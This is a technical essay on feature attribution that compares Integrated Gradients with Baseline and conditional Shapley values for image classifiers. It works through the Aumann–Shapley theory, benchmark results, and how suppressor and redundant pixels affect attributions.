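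These theorems establish which properties a user gets by choosing IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do not present them as proof that IG is the best method, and they note that in cost sharing no method can have every desirable property. The theorems also do not limit how far IG can be from Baseline Shapley for a given network and photograph. That distance depends on how differently the network responds to dimmed and to masked versions of the photograph, which has to be measured.

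## Whether a large number of pixels brings the two together

IG and Baseline Shapley can differ greatly with two pixels, but they could plausibly be close on photographs. A photograph given to GoogLeNet has 50,176 pixels, and switching one on or off hardly changes the score. Aumann and Shapley developed their theory for games with very many players, each of whom matters little alone. If the Shapley value approaches IG as the number of pixels grows, the two-pixel examples are irrelevant in practice.

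If we keep every pixel either on or off and increase only the number of pixels, whether Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value converge depends on the model. Dividing each pixel's brightness into small steps can't answer this question, because it leaves the number of pixels unchanged.

They do converge if we adapt the function $x_1x_2^2$ by replacing each of its two pixels with a region of $n$ pixels. The score is now the mean brightness of region A times the square of the mean brightness of region B. Let the image be white and the baseline black. IG gives region A the integral of $t^2$, which is ⅓ for every $n$. For Baseline Shapley, we keep each pixel with probability $t$. The mean brightness of B is then $t$ on average, but it varies between random masks with a variance of $t(1-t)/n$, so the expected square is $t^2 + t(1-t)/n$. By Owen's formula, the Baseline Shapley values in region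 A add up to

$$\int_0^1 \Big[t^2 + \frac{t(1-t)}{n}\Big]dt = \frac13 + \frac{1}{6n}.$$

With one pixel per region, the formula gives ½, as before. With 100 pixels it gives 0.335, compared with 0.333 for IG. The two values are close because a large random sample of B's pixels has nearly the same mean brightness as a dimmed B. The same formula applies to a single pixel whose brightness is divided into $n$ steps, because the score depends on B only through its mean, and $n$ pixels contribute to that mean exactly as $n$ steps of one pixel would.

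### The Aumann–Shapley value

In Aumann and Shapley's theory, which *OperatorSHAP* summarises, the players are the points of a continuous space, such as a line or a square. A set of players is a region of that space, possibly in several pieces, and the game $v$ assigns a worth to every region. A value is a rule that gives a share to every region rather than to every player, because a single point has no area. The shares of separate regions must add up, and the share of the whole space must equal its worth. When two games are added, each region's shares must add too. The shares can't depend on how the players are labelled, and no region can have a negative share if adding players never lowers the worth. These conditions single out the Shapley value when there are finitely many players, but with infinitely many they single out a value only for certain classes of games.

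The class that matters here consists of games whose worth depends smoothly on a finite number of averages over regions:

$$v(S) = f\big(\mu_1(S),\dots,\mu_m(S)\big).$$

Each $\mu_i(S)$ is a proportion between 0 and 1, for example the share of region $i$ that the set $S$ covers, and no single point may account for a positive part of it. The function $f$ must have continuous derivatives and equal zero when all the proportions are zero. Each set $S$ then receives a share that follows from a rule called the diagonal formula:

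$$\text{share of } S = \sum_{i=1}^m \mu_i(S)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt .$$

The diagonal comes from letting the players arrive in random order. When a fraction $t$ of them has arrived, they cover a fraction $t$ of each region, whichever random order is drawn. A small group that arrives at this moment changes the worth by its share of each region times the corresponding derivative of $f$, and the integral averages this change over all moments. Owen's formula for finitely many players uses the same diagonal, but with the expected worth over random masks in place of $f$. With infinitely many players, the randomness averages out, so that expectation is $f$ itself.

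If the proportions represent the brightness of different regions, $f(t,\dots,t)$ is the score of the dimmed image, and the diagonal formula gives the sum of the IG attributions in a region.

We can also approach the value through finite games. We divide the space into a finite number of cells, treat each cell as one player, and compute ordinary Shapley values. For games in the smooth class, these values converge to the shares in the diagonal formula as the cells get smaller. Some games with a less smooth $f$ still have a value, but this convergence is not guaranteed for them.

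### A proof for neural operators

*OperatorSHAP* applies the theory to neural operators, networks that take a function as input, such as the temperature along a rod, and predict another, such as the temperature a minute later. The same trained network accepts the input at 128 points or at 1,024, so the number of players can grow while the model stays the same. GoogLeNet has a fixed input size, so the limit can't be tested on it with finer and finer images.

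The proof covers the space with a fixed set of smooth masks that add up to one everywhere. If a set of players contains 30% of a mask, the network receives that mask's part of the input moved 30% of the way from the baseline to its actual value. The output at a chosen point is then a function of finitely many proportions, and it is smooth if the network is. The paper proves that a standard design, the Fourier neural operator, meets this condition when its activation functions are smooth. The game then has a unique Aumann–Shapley value, which equals IG computed for each mask and weighted by the proportion of the mask that the set contains.

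This construction assumes that removing some of the pixels in a region is equivalent to dimming it, which is part of what we want to know about images. The input within a mask becomes dimmer when 70% of the mask's points are absent, but a patch of a photograph becomes speckled when 70% of its pixels are black. The paper's experiments do switch individual grid points on and off by giving each one its own mask. However, the set of masks then changes with every grid, and the paper acknowledges that its convergence theorem strictly applies to one fixed set.

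For these on-off games, the paper gives a plot rather than a proof, using Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. Individual shares shrink as players are added, so the plot multiplies each Shapley value by the number of players and compares the results with an estimate of the continuous Aumann–Shapley density. The match is closer with 128 players than with 32. However, the estimate comes from a network trained on Shapley values from finite grids, so the plot is not an independent check of the limit.

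### A score for which more pixels do not help

An artificial example shows how an image model can fall outside the theorem. The model scores images for a bright object against a smooth background. Its score is the mean brightness of region A times $(1 - r)$, where $r$ is the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels in region B. The baseline is all zeros and the image all ones, so the score rises from 0 to 1.

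Dimming the image keeps all the pixels in B equal, so $r$ and its derivatives are zero at every brightness $t$. IG therefore gives region A the whole score and region B nothing.

Random masking does create texture. Keep each pixel in A with probability $p$ and each pixel in B with probability $q$. Two neighbours in B differ if we keep one and remove the other, which happens with probability $2q(1-q)$, and their squared difference is then 1. The masks in A and B are independent, so the expected score is

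$$\tilde v(p,q) = p\,\big[1 - 2q(1-q)\big].$$

This is the multilinear extension with all the probabilities in A set to $p$ and all those in B set to $q$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is the sum of the derivatives for all the pixels in A, so Owen's formula gives the total for each region:

$$\phi_A = \int_0^1 \big[1-2t(1-t)\big]dt = \frac23, \qquad \phi_B = \int_0^1 t\,(4t-2)\,dt = \frac13 .$$

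The gap between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value is the same for a hundred pixels as for a million, because the number of pixels doesn't appear in the calculation. At $t = 0.5$ the dimmed image scores 0.5, while the masked images average 0.25. Region B's pixels have a total Shapley value of 1/3 because the effect of adding a pixel depends on how many are already present. While fewer than half the pixels are present, a new pixel in B tends to add speckle, and these early contributions total −1/12. Later pixels fill in the remaining holes and contribute +5/12. This gain outweighs the early loss because region A is brighter by then, so removing speckle raises the score more.

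The example doesn't contradict Aumann and Shapley, because its score is not a smooth function of a fixed set of averages. A checkerboard of single pixels and a checkerboard of 2-by-2 blocks both have an average brightness of about ½ over any region much larger than the blocks. But every pair of neighbouring pixels differs in the first pattern and only half of the pairs differ in the second, so $r$ is 1 for the first and ½ for the second. Making the pixels smaller doesn't change this, because the score still depends on whether each pixel differs from the one next to it.

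The result changes if the model blurs the image first. Suppose it averages separate blocks of $k$ pixels and then compares neighbouring blocks. The expected squared difference falls to $2t(1-t)/k$, and B's share falls from ⅓ to $1/(3k)$. With blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, B receives less than 1%. So the size of the gap depends on how many pixels the model averages before its first nonlinear step, not on how many pixels the image has.

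A ReLU network can't compute the products and squares in this score exactly, but it can compute a similar score, namely the mean brightness of A minus the average absolute difference between neighbours in B, or zero if that is negative. When we dim the image, this score is $t$, and IG again credits only region A. (The absolute difference has no derivative where neighbours are equal, as they are along the whole path, but standard software returns a gradient of zero there if the network builds the difference from two ReLUs.) When we mask an image with many pixels, the score is close to zero until half of them are present and then close to $t(2t-1)$. The Baseline Shapley totals approach ½ for each region, so the two methods differ even more than before.

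Convolutional networks contain both kinds of operation. GoogLeNet's first layer computes weighted sums over patches of 7 by 7 pixels. A filter whose weights all have the same sign blurs the speckle, while one that subtracts neighbouring pixels from one another, as an edge detector does, responds to it strongly. We can't determine from the theory alone which effect dominates in a trained network. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) raises a related doubt about treating individual players as negligible, because a real model has a limited number of inputs and some may matter a great deal individually.

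### Measurements with few inputs

The most reliable comparisons involve small models, for which exact Shapley values can be computed. Ancona and colleagues trained a network to predict the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 inputs (age, sex and 16 voice measurements). They computed exact Shapley values for 100 test cases, using 262,144 network evaluations for each. They compared IG and several other methods with these values, measuring both the size of the errors and the agreement in ranking. IG was a poorer approximation than their own method, which estimates the average effect of adding an input to random sets of a given size.

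They repeated the test on two models with more inputs, estimating the Shapley values by sampling random orders. One model classified DNA sequences of 200 letters, and the sampling took about 800,000 iterations for each of 50 sequences. The other was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. The players were the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, and the estimates for 50 images took about four hours. IG again had clearly larger errors than their method. They published the errors only as curves, and described gradient-based methods as fast but coarse approximations to the Shapley value. The digit test is the most relevant to photographs, since it used single pixels and a convolutional network, but both the images and the network were tiny.

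Feng and colleagues found fairly small differences in their simulations partly because of the baseline they chose. The inputs ranged from −1 to 2, and the baseline was the midpoint, 0.5, so no input was more than 1.5 away from it. For the term $0.5x_3x_4^2$ in their second function, the two methods differ by one twelfth of the change in $x_3$ times the square of the change in $x_4$, which is at most 0.28. With a baseline of −1, the difference could have reached 2.25, eight times as much. A black baseline for a photograph resembles the second case because it lies at the end of every pixel's range.

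Tests in toy mazes suggest that the images along IG's path are part of the reason its scores differ from Shapley values. In *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) treated each combination of a position and a move as a player, with 12 players in a 2-by-2 maze and 20 in a 2-by-3 maze. The worth of a set was the highest reward possible from any ordering of its moves. They trained small networks to reproduce this reward and ranked the players by IG with a zero, mean or random baseline. They also tried a variant that starts IG from many partly masked inputs and averages the results. Under two reward rules in each maze, the variant's ranking was closer to the true Shapley ranking than the ranking from any of the ordinary baselines.

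That result fits the distinction between dimming and masking, since the variant evaluates the network on inputs where some players are fully present and others start out absent. The paper's theoretical argument is weaker. Its theorem shows only that IG and the Aumann–Shapley value have the same total, which completeness already guarantees, and Liu and colleagues warn that the straight path may give inaccurate attributions for individual features. They also tested the variant on ImageNet photographs but didn't compare it with computed Shapley values there.

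*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) reports scores on XAI-BENCH, a benchmark of synthetic data that scores attributions by their agreement with known Shapley values. Higher scores mean closer agreement.

| Method | Agreement with the Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Random attributions | −0.060 |
| Guided IG (a path that adapts to the gradients) | 0.681 |
| IG with a zero baseline | 0.714 |
| Expected IG (baselines drawn from the data) | 0.814 |
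| DeepSHAP (a layer-by-layer approximation) | 0.821 |
| KernelSHAP (an estimate from sampled sets) | 0.901 |

IG is far better than chance but further from the Shapley values than the methods designed to estimate them. However, the score doesn't isolate the gap between dimming and masking. XAI-BENCH's reference values are conditional Shapley values, which average over absent features given the present ones. It can compute these averages because it generates its inputs from known distributions. Part of IG's shortfall may therefore come from treating absent features differently. IG's improvement when baselines are drawn from the data also suggests this.

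### Up to 1,024 players

*OperatorSHAP* reports the most extensive numerical comparison, on grids of up to 1,024 cells, each either on or off. Its models predict physical processes rather than classify images, but a two-dimensional grid of cells is at least similar in form to a small image. The reference values come from a sampling method that evaluates the network 300,000 times for each explanation.

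With 64 players, IG's correlation with the reference was 0.999 for Burgers' equation, but only 0.73 for waves in shallow water, a chemical reaction that forms patterns as it spreads, and air flowing around a wing. For the wing, the typical error was as large as the Shapley values themselves. The paper attributes the good results on most equations to their games being close to additive. If so, IG would match the Shapley value on these equations with any number of players, so we can learn little from their high correlations about the effect of adding more.

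The correlations also become less informative as the number of players grows. On the one-dimensional heat equation, IG's correlation with the sampled Shapley reference fell from 1.000 with 64 players to 0.945 with 1,024. The heat equation is linear, so IG and Shapley should coincide apart from small errors in the trained network. Most of the drop must therefore come from noise in the reference, which estimates 16 times as many values with the same number of evaluations.

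Another measure in the paper avoids this problem because it doesn't use the reference. It measures how well the sum of the attributions for a random set of cells predicts the model's output when those cells are switched on. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse. The random sets follow a weighting for which exact Shapley values give the best fit among attributions with the right total. If IG fits much worse than another method, its attributions must therefore be some distance from the Shapley values. The table compares IG with the paper's own estimator, a network that learns to predict Shapley values.

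| Process | IG, 64 players | Estimator, 64 | IG, 256 | Estimator, 256 | IG, 1,024 | Estimator, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (2D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Burgers (1D) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Shallow water (2D) | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reaction and diffusion (2D) | −1.25 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

On shallow water, IG starts well behind and catches up, as we'd expect if more players bring the methods together. On reaction and diffusion the gap narrows too, but IG is still clearly behind at 1,024 players. Some of the improvement may instead be because the networks responded unusually erratically on the 8-by-8 grid with 64 players, which was coarser than the two-dimensional grids they had trained on, with 16 to 128 points per side.

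Smooth activation functions mattered less than the proof suggests. For Burgers' equation with 256 players, IG's correlation with the Shapley estimates was 0.997 with a smooth function and 0.994 with ReLU. A jump in the output is far more damaging. The paper also replaced the predicted quantity with a yes-or-no answer, which was 1 if the prediction was closer to its value for the full input than to its value for the baseline. The gradient was then zero almost everywhere, so IG gave every cell zero, although the Shapley values add up to 1. The same would happen if we applied IG to a classifier's final label instead of its score.

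### Photographs

Very few studies have compared the two methods pixel by pixel on large image networks. Sampling a thousand random pixel orders for a single photograph would take about 50 million evaluations of GoogLeNet. Zhuo and Ge note that sampling methods for Shapley values have to merge the pixels of ImageNet photographs into larger patches, so the players become patches instead of pixels. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) write in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* that previous work had computed Baseline Shapley only for very small images or from as few as ten samples, so it was unclear how its attributions differ from those of IG on image classifiers.

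Their method puts the pixels in random order, divides them into batches, and moves one batch after another from the baseline to the image. The pixels in a batch move together, as in IG, and the final attributions are an average over many orders. The method is Baseline Shapley if each batch contains a single pixel, IG if one batch contains all the pixels, and something between the two for other batch sizes. For every batch size, it satisfies eight axioms that IG and Baseline Shapley share, including completeness, linearity and symmetry, so these axioms can't be used to choose between batch sizes.

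Schut and colleagues tested the method on a small network for pictures of clothing and on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and a Vision Transformer. Even with large batches, its attribution maps were very similar to sampled Baseline Shapley maps and took orders of magnitude less computation. The IG maps looked different. In photographs of Dalmatians, IG placed strongly positive and strongly negative values side by side, even in areas of nearly constant colour. If a large number of pixels were enough to make IG and Baseline Shapley agree, the method's maps should have changed little between small batches and a single batch of all the pixels.

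The example of the bright object and the smooth background shows why large batches can be so close to Baseline Shapley. Suppose there are many pixels in $K$ equal batches. When $k$ batches are fully on and the next one is at brightness $\alpha$, the expected squared difference between neighbours in B is twice the variance of a pixel's brightness:

$$2\left[\frac{k+\alpha^2}{K} - \Big(\frac{k+\alpha}{K}\Big)^2\right].$$

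Averaged over the whole path, this is $\frac13 - \frac{1}{3K}$, so region A receives $\frac23 + \frac{1}{3K}$. With one batch, this equals the IG value of 1. With two batches it is 0.83, and with ten it is 0.70, close to the Baseline Shapley value of 0.67. With just a few batches, the model is already evaluated on speckled images along most of the path, so adding the pixels one by one instead of in groups makes little further difference.

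## What "ignoring correlations between pixels" can mean

Neither IG nor Baseline Shapley uses any data, so if we kept a trained network fixed and swapped its training photographs for others, every attribution would stay the same. In this literal sense, both methods ignore all correlations between pixels, so any difference between their attributions on a given network can't come from one of them taking correlations into account. Correlations could still explain why both give poor attributions, because they affect what the network learns and which altered images look realistic.

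When Axiotis and colleagues blame IG's shortcomings on correlated features, the charge could have at least three meanings:

- Off-distribution images: the method gives absent pixels values that don't fit the present ones, so the attributions depend on how the model responds to images unlike its training data.
- Suppressor pixels: the method credits pixels that say nothing about the label by themselves but help the model cancel noise in other pixels.
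- Redundant pixels: when several pixels carry the same information, the method divides the credit according to which of them the model happens to read.

### Correlation is not interaction

Pixels are correlated when their values vary together in the data, which is different from interacting in a model, where the effect of one pixel depends on the value of another. IG and Baseline Shapley disagree on $x_1x_2^2$ because its two pixels interact, and we can calculate the disagreement without knowing anything about the data. A linear model has no interactions, even if its input pixels are strongly correlated.

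Interactions and correlations are easy to confuse because their effects can cancel. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) compares two ways of generating a quantity $Y$ from two normally distributed features with variance 1. In the first, the features are independent and $Y = X_1 + X_2$. In the second, they have a correlation of 0.5 and $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt6\,X_1X_2$. In both cases, each feature alone predicts half of the variance of $Y$, and the two together predict all of it. In the second case, the interaction adds variance that only the pair can predict, but the correlation makes the features' individual predictions overlap by the same amount, so the effects cancel. Shapley values based on the variance each set of features predicts are therefore the same in both cases. The example concerns importance over a whole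 data set rather than attributions for one image, but it shows why a score that changes when pixels are correlated isn't enough to tell whether correlation or interaction is responsible.

### Images unlike the training data

Baseline Shapley evaluates the network on speckled images, which it was not trained to score sensibly. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many scattered black pixels as a dog. The Shapley values for a photograph of a dog would then partly describe the classifier's response to speckle. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the more general point that a model can match the true function on all realistic inputs but differ from it elsewhere, and that the two may then have drastically different Shapley values.

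Correlation makes this problem worse because it makes most mixtures unrealistic. If pixels were independent, we could replace half of a photograph with pixels from another one and the result would be as typical as either. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes the opposite extreme, in which one feature is the product of two others, so almost any change to that feature alone produces an input that can't occur. Images can also be off-distribution when pixels are independent. If the pixels always lie between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, a black pixel is unlike anything in the data.

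IG seems better protected, since its path contains only dimmed images. With a black baseline, dimming preserves the ratios between pixels, so two pixels that are equal in every photograph are also equal in every dimmed photograph. But the gradient measures what happens when one pixel changes and the others do not. Consider the model

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + k\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

on data in which the two pixels are always equal. The term in brackets is then zero, and the model returns $x_1$ for every real image and every dimmed one, whatever $k$ is. For the image (1, 1), IG attributes $1+k$ to pixel 1 and $-k$ to pixel 2. With $k = 10$ these are 11 and −10, although the model does nothing on the data except return the brightness of a pixel. So IG can depend on off-distribution behaviour even when every image on its path is realistic.

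### A pixel that only cancels noise

Suppose that pixel 1 contains a signal plus noise, $x_1 = s + n$, and pixel 2 contains only the noise, $x_2 = n$. A model that has to recover the signal should subtract one from the other:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = s .$$

Pixel 2 is a suppressor pixel. It is useless alone, but together with pixel 1 it makes the answer perfect. In a photograph, a patch of wall could be a suppressor if it shows how strong the lighting is, which lets a network correct the brightness of an object elsewhere.

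*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) applies the same model to brain recordings in which one channel picks up brain activity and a heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier gives the channels weights of 1 and −1, which cancels the heartbeat. A surgeon who assumed that large weights show where a brain function is located could cut in the wrong place.

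With a signal of 1 and noise of 3, the image is (4, 3) and the output is 1. IG from a zero baseline multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, which gives +4 to pixel 1 and −3 to pixel 2. If the noise were 30, the attributions would be +31 and −30, and the output would still be 1. Baseline Shapley gives the same attributions because the model is linear, so this failure is not an approximation error.

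Conditional Shapley does take the correlation between the pixels into account. Let the signal and the noise be independent and standard normal. With neither pixel known, the expected output is 0. If we know only that pixel 1 is 4, signal and noise are equally plausible sources of it, so the expected signal is 2. If we know only pixel 2, the expected signal is still 0. With both, it is 1. The average marginal contributions are

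$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(1-0) = 1.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-2) = -0.5 .$$

Conditional Shapley still gives the suppressor pixel some credit, but usually less than IG does. The credit is $(s-n)/4$, compared with $-n$ under IG, and its standard deviation over many images is 0.35, compared with 1 for IG. But conditional Shapley isn't better on every image. When the signal is 1 and the noise is 0, IG gives the other pixel 1 and the suppressor pixel 0, as we would want. Conditional Shapley gives them 0.75 and 0.25, because once the other pixel is known, learning that there is no noise raises the expected signal from 0.5 to 1.

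The example also shows how correlation can look like interaction. In the baseline game, the pixels are worth 4 and −3 separately and 1 together, so their effects add up. In the conditional game, they are worth 2 and 0 separately but 1 together, so their effects don't add up, even though the model is linear. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) draws the same contrast. The residual from fitting an additive game reflects interactions in the model if the values filled in for absent features don't depend on the present ones, and dependence between the features if the value function is conditional.

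*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a more general case. The label is +1 or −1 and appears only in feature 1, while both features contain noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best classifier gives feature 2, the suppressor, a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times that of feature 1. IG multiplies this weight by the feature's difference from its baseline value, so the suppressor gets credit whenever the noise is correlated and the feature isn't at its baseline. (The formula printed for IG contains squared feature values, which a linear model can't produce, but the conclusion holds.) Wilming and colleagues found that random-baseline and conditional Shapley also credit the suppressor. Keeping only the top-ranked features may not exclude suppressors, because in another of Haufe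 and colleagues' examples the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

Some methods do give the suppressor nothing. Haufe and colleagues propose replacing the weights of a linear model with the covariance between each channel and the model's output. In the two-pixel example, this covariance is 1 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2, because signal and noise are independent. The result is a single map for the whole data set, not one for each image. It also judges pixels one at a time, and Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, object that such methods miss information that exists only in combinations. If two independent pixels are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and the label is their product, each pixel alone reveals nothing, but the two together reveal everything. (Martin and Haufe's own illustration uses pixels that are 0 or 1, for which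 each pixel alone is in fact informative.)

Whether suppressor credit is a mistake depends on the question. Pixel 2 should get credit if an engineer wants to know what the model uses, since setting it to zero would change the output from 1 to 4, but not if a doctor wants to know where the disease shows in a scan. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that such attributions may lead someone to recommend changing a suppressor, which would alter the model's prediction but not the condition it predicts.

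Removal tests fit the engineer's view, because they also count the suppressor pixel as important. In a linear model, setting a pixel to its baseline value changes the output by exactly that pixel's IG attribution. In the two-pixel model, setting the suppressor, pixel 2, to zero raises the mean squared error over images from 0 to 1, and setting pixel 1 to zero raises it to 2. Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for pixel flipping, a common removal test. Suppressor pixels can therefore explain why IG does badly when we compare its maps with the known location of an object, but they can't easily explain low scores on removal tests.

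It is also unclear how common suppressors are in real images. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods, including SHAP, failed to reject known suppressors in simulations. It called the size of the effect in practice "hard to estimate" and likely to vary between fields.

### Two pixels with the same information

Now return to the model that reads only the first of two equal pixels, but let the pixels have an average of 0 over the data. For the image (1, 1) and a baseline of zero, IG and Baseline Shapley give 1 to pixel 1 and 0 to pixel 2. Conditional Shapley gives each pixel 0.5, because whichever arrives first settles the output. (With pixels of 0 or 1, each got only 0.25 because the average output was already 0.5, which left half as much credit to divide.)

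The data don't determine which of the two pixels a model should use. All four models in the following table return the same output for every image in which the two pixels are equal.

| Model | IG and Baseline Shapley | Conditional Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $2x_1-x_2$ | 2 and −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

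The first model still reads pixel 1 on off-distribution images, so it does nothing unusual there. It also has no suppressor pixel, because both pixels are informative. Redundancy is therefore separate from the other two, although it allows training to produce a model like the last one. That model illustrates the worry that setting highly correlated features independently can produce implausibly large attributions. Sarpong and Commey trace this worry to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on risk management.

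Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly equal, so a network can weight the pixels in a smooth patch in many different ways and produce almost the same output. This could explain why Schut and colleagues saw strongly positive and negative values side by side in IG maps of Dalmatians. Redundant weights alone can't explain why their Baseline Shapley maps for the same networks looked different, because the two methods always agree on a linear model.

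Conditional Shapley spreads credit evenly over copies, but Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one feature also changes the credit of the other features, even if the model behaves identically on all the data. Suppose the model multiplies two independent pixels, A and B, each with an average of 0, and both are 1 in the image. Neither pixel alone changes the expected output, so each gets ½. Now add a copy of B as a third player. Pixel A contributes 1 unless it arrives before both B and the copy, so its share rises to ⅔, and B and its copy get ⅙ each. With 99 identical B pixels, A would get 0.99 and all the B pixels together 0.01. In a photograph, the credit of a region could therefore depend on how many nearly identical pixels the camera recorded there.

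### Is conditional Shapley a cure?

Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether the values that replace absent features should depend on the present ones. They often call conditional Shapley "observational" or "on-manifold", and random-baseline Shapley "interventional" or "off-manifold", where the manifold is the set of realistic inputs. Baseline Shapley belongs with random-baseline Shapley, since Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) show in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that random-baseline values are averages of single-baseline attributions.

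Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional Shapley. Their clearest experiment used 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features took the opposite value. A standard outlier detector identified every outlier. Those five features broke the pattern, so they should get the five largest Shapley values. Random-baseline Shapley failed to give them the five largest values in a quarter of cases with very little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional Shapley made far fewer errors.

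Mixing data points caused this. Combining features from a normal point near 0 with features from a normal point near 1 creates an outlier, and the detector responds to it. This is strong evidence that off-distribution inputs can ruin attributions, because Frye and colleagues knew both the right answer and the exact data distribution. But it is an extreme case, because the detector's only purpose was to detect broken correlations, and a photograph classifier may be less sensitive to them.

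Frye and colleagues also tested 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Conditional Shapley maps followed the pen strokes, while random-baseline maps were fainter and more diffuse, though a clearer map isn't necessarily more accurate. To compute the conditional values, they trained a second network to predict the classifier's output from a subset of the pixels. Its mean squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.045 when they filled in the missing pixels from random digits. Conditional values are therefore feasible for small black-and-white images, but photographs are much harder to predict from a few of their pixels.

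*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues the other side from causality. It distinguishes the features of an object in the world from the inputs of the program that processes them. Two pixels may be equal because they show the same surface, but they are separate inputs to the program, and we can set one without changing the other. To find the effect of setting some inputs, we should draw the rest from their usual distribution, without conditioning on the values we set. The value function of random-baseline Shapley does this. If the model reads only pixel 1, changing pixel 2 cannot affect the output, so pixel 2 should get no attribution. The paper also warns against trying to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

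The two sides disagree most visibly about discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then adjusted it to stop depending directly on the sex input. The adjusted network made the same prediction in 98.5% of cases, presumably because it inferred much the same information from other inputs. The random-baseline value of sex fell to zero, while conditional Shapley explained both networks similarly. Frye and colleagues conclude that the random-baseline version can hide bias. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite error, where an auditor sees credit assigned to a protected feature and wrongly concludes that the model is sensitive to it. The two conclusions are compatible, because conditional Shapley can reveal that a model's outputs are associated with sex, while random-baseline Shapley can reveal whether the model depends directly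 on that input.

Sundararajan and Najmi's other objection is that conditional Shapley gives all features equal credit when the input's values occur nowhere else in the data. This objection is harder to answer for images. With their diabetes data, they tried treating nearly equal values as equal, but the attributions changed with the tolerance, and they had no good reason to prefer one tolerance over another. In practice, conditional Shapley for photographs therefore requires a separate model of what photographs look like, and errors in that model cause errors in the attributions.

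Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version suits a different purpose, and they test this in two settings:

- Loans: they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, then set each applicant's features to the average in order of attribution. The predicted risk fell much faster with random-baseline Shapley than with conditional Shapley.
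- Genes: they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. For a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, conditional Shapley recovered more of the 40.

No ranking could have beaten random-baseline Shapley in the loan test, because in a linear model the change from setting a feature to its average is exactly that feature's random-baseline Shapley value. An image test that sets pixels to a baseline favours Baseline Shapley for much the same reason. The gene result is more informative because the right answer came from outside the model. Even there, Chen and colleagues got similar results by keeping random-baseline Shapley and training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This took seconds, whereas calculating conditional Shapley values took six hours. Poor attributions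 of redundant features may therefore call for changing the model rather than the attribution method.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* takes a middle position. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the method treats absent features as independent of the present ones but counts only realistic combinations. It therefore addresses off-distribution inputs without crediting a pixel merely because it resembles another.

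None of this deals fully with suppressors. Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood sugar. Given a high reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because it explains the reading. Conditional Shapley therefore counts carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes, although one breakfast doesn't affect whether the patient has the disease. Martin and Haufe argue that no method can avoid this from data alone, and that we need to know what causes what. Their alternative, cc-Shapley, sets the other features by intervention instead of observing them.

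If we treat the noise pixel in the two-pixel example as a cause of the other pixel, cc-Shapley gives 1.5 to pixel 1 and 0 to pixel 2, the suppressor. But these values no longer add up to the output of 1. Also, pixels in a photograph depend on objects and lighting that aren't in the data, not on one another, so the causal knowledge that the method needs is rarely available.

### What the hypothesis predicts

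If correlation is the reason IG scores poorly, experiments should find three things.

Scores should fall when only the correlation rises. The experimenter has to retrain the model at each level of correlation, because IG's attributions for a fixed model and image can't change. In Wilming and colleagues' example with equally strong noise in both features, the suppressor's weight relative to the informative feature's grows in size from 0 to 0.8 as the noise correlation rises from 0 to 0.8. The classifier also becomes more accurate because it can cancel more of the noise, so a fair comparison should keep accuracy constant. Synthetic images, such as those in the XAI-TRIS benchmark, let the experimenter vary the noise while the correct answer stays known.

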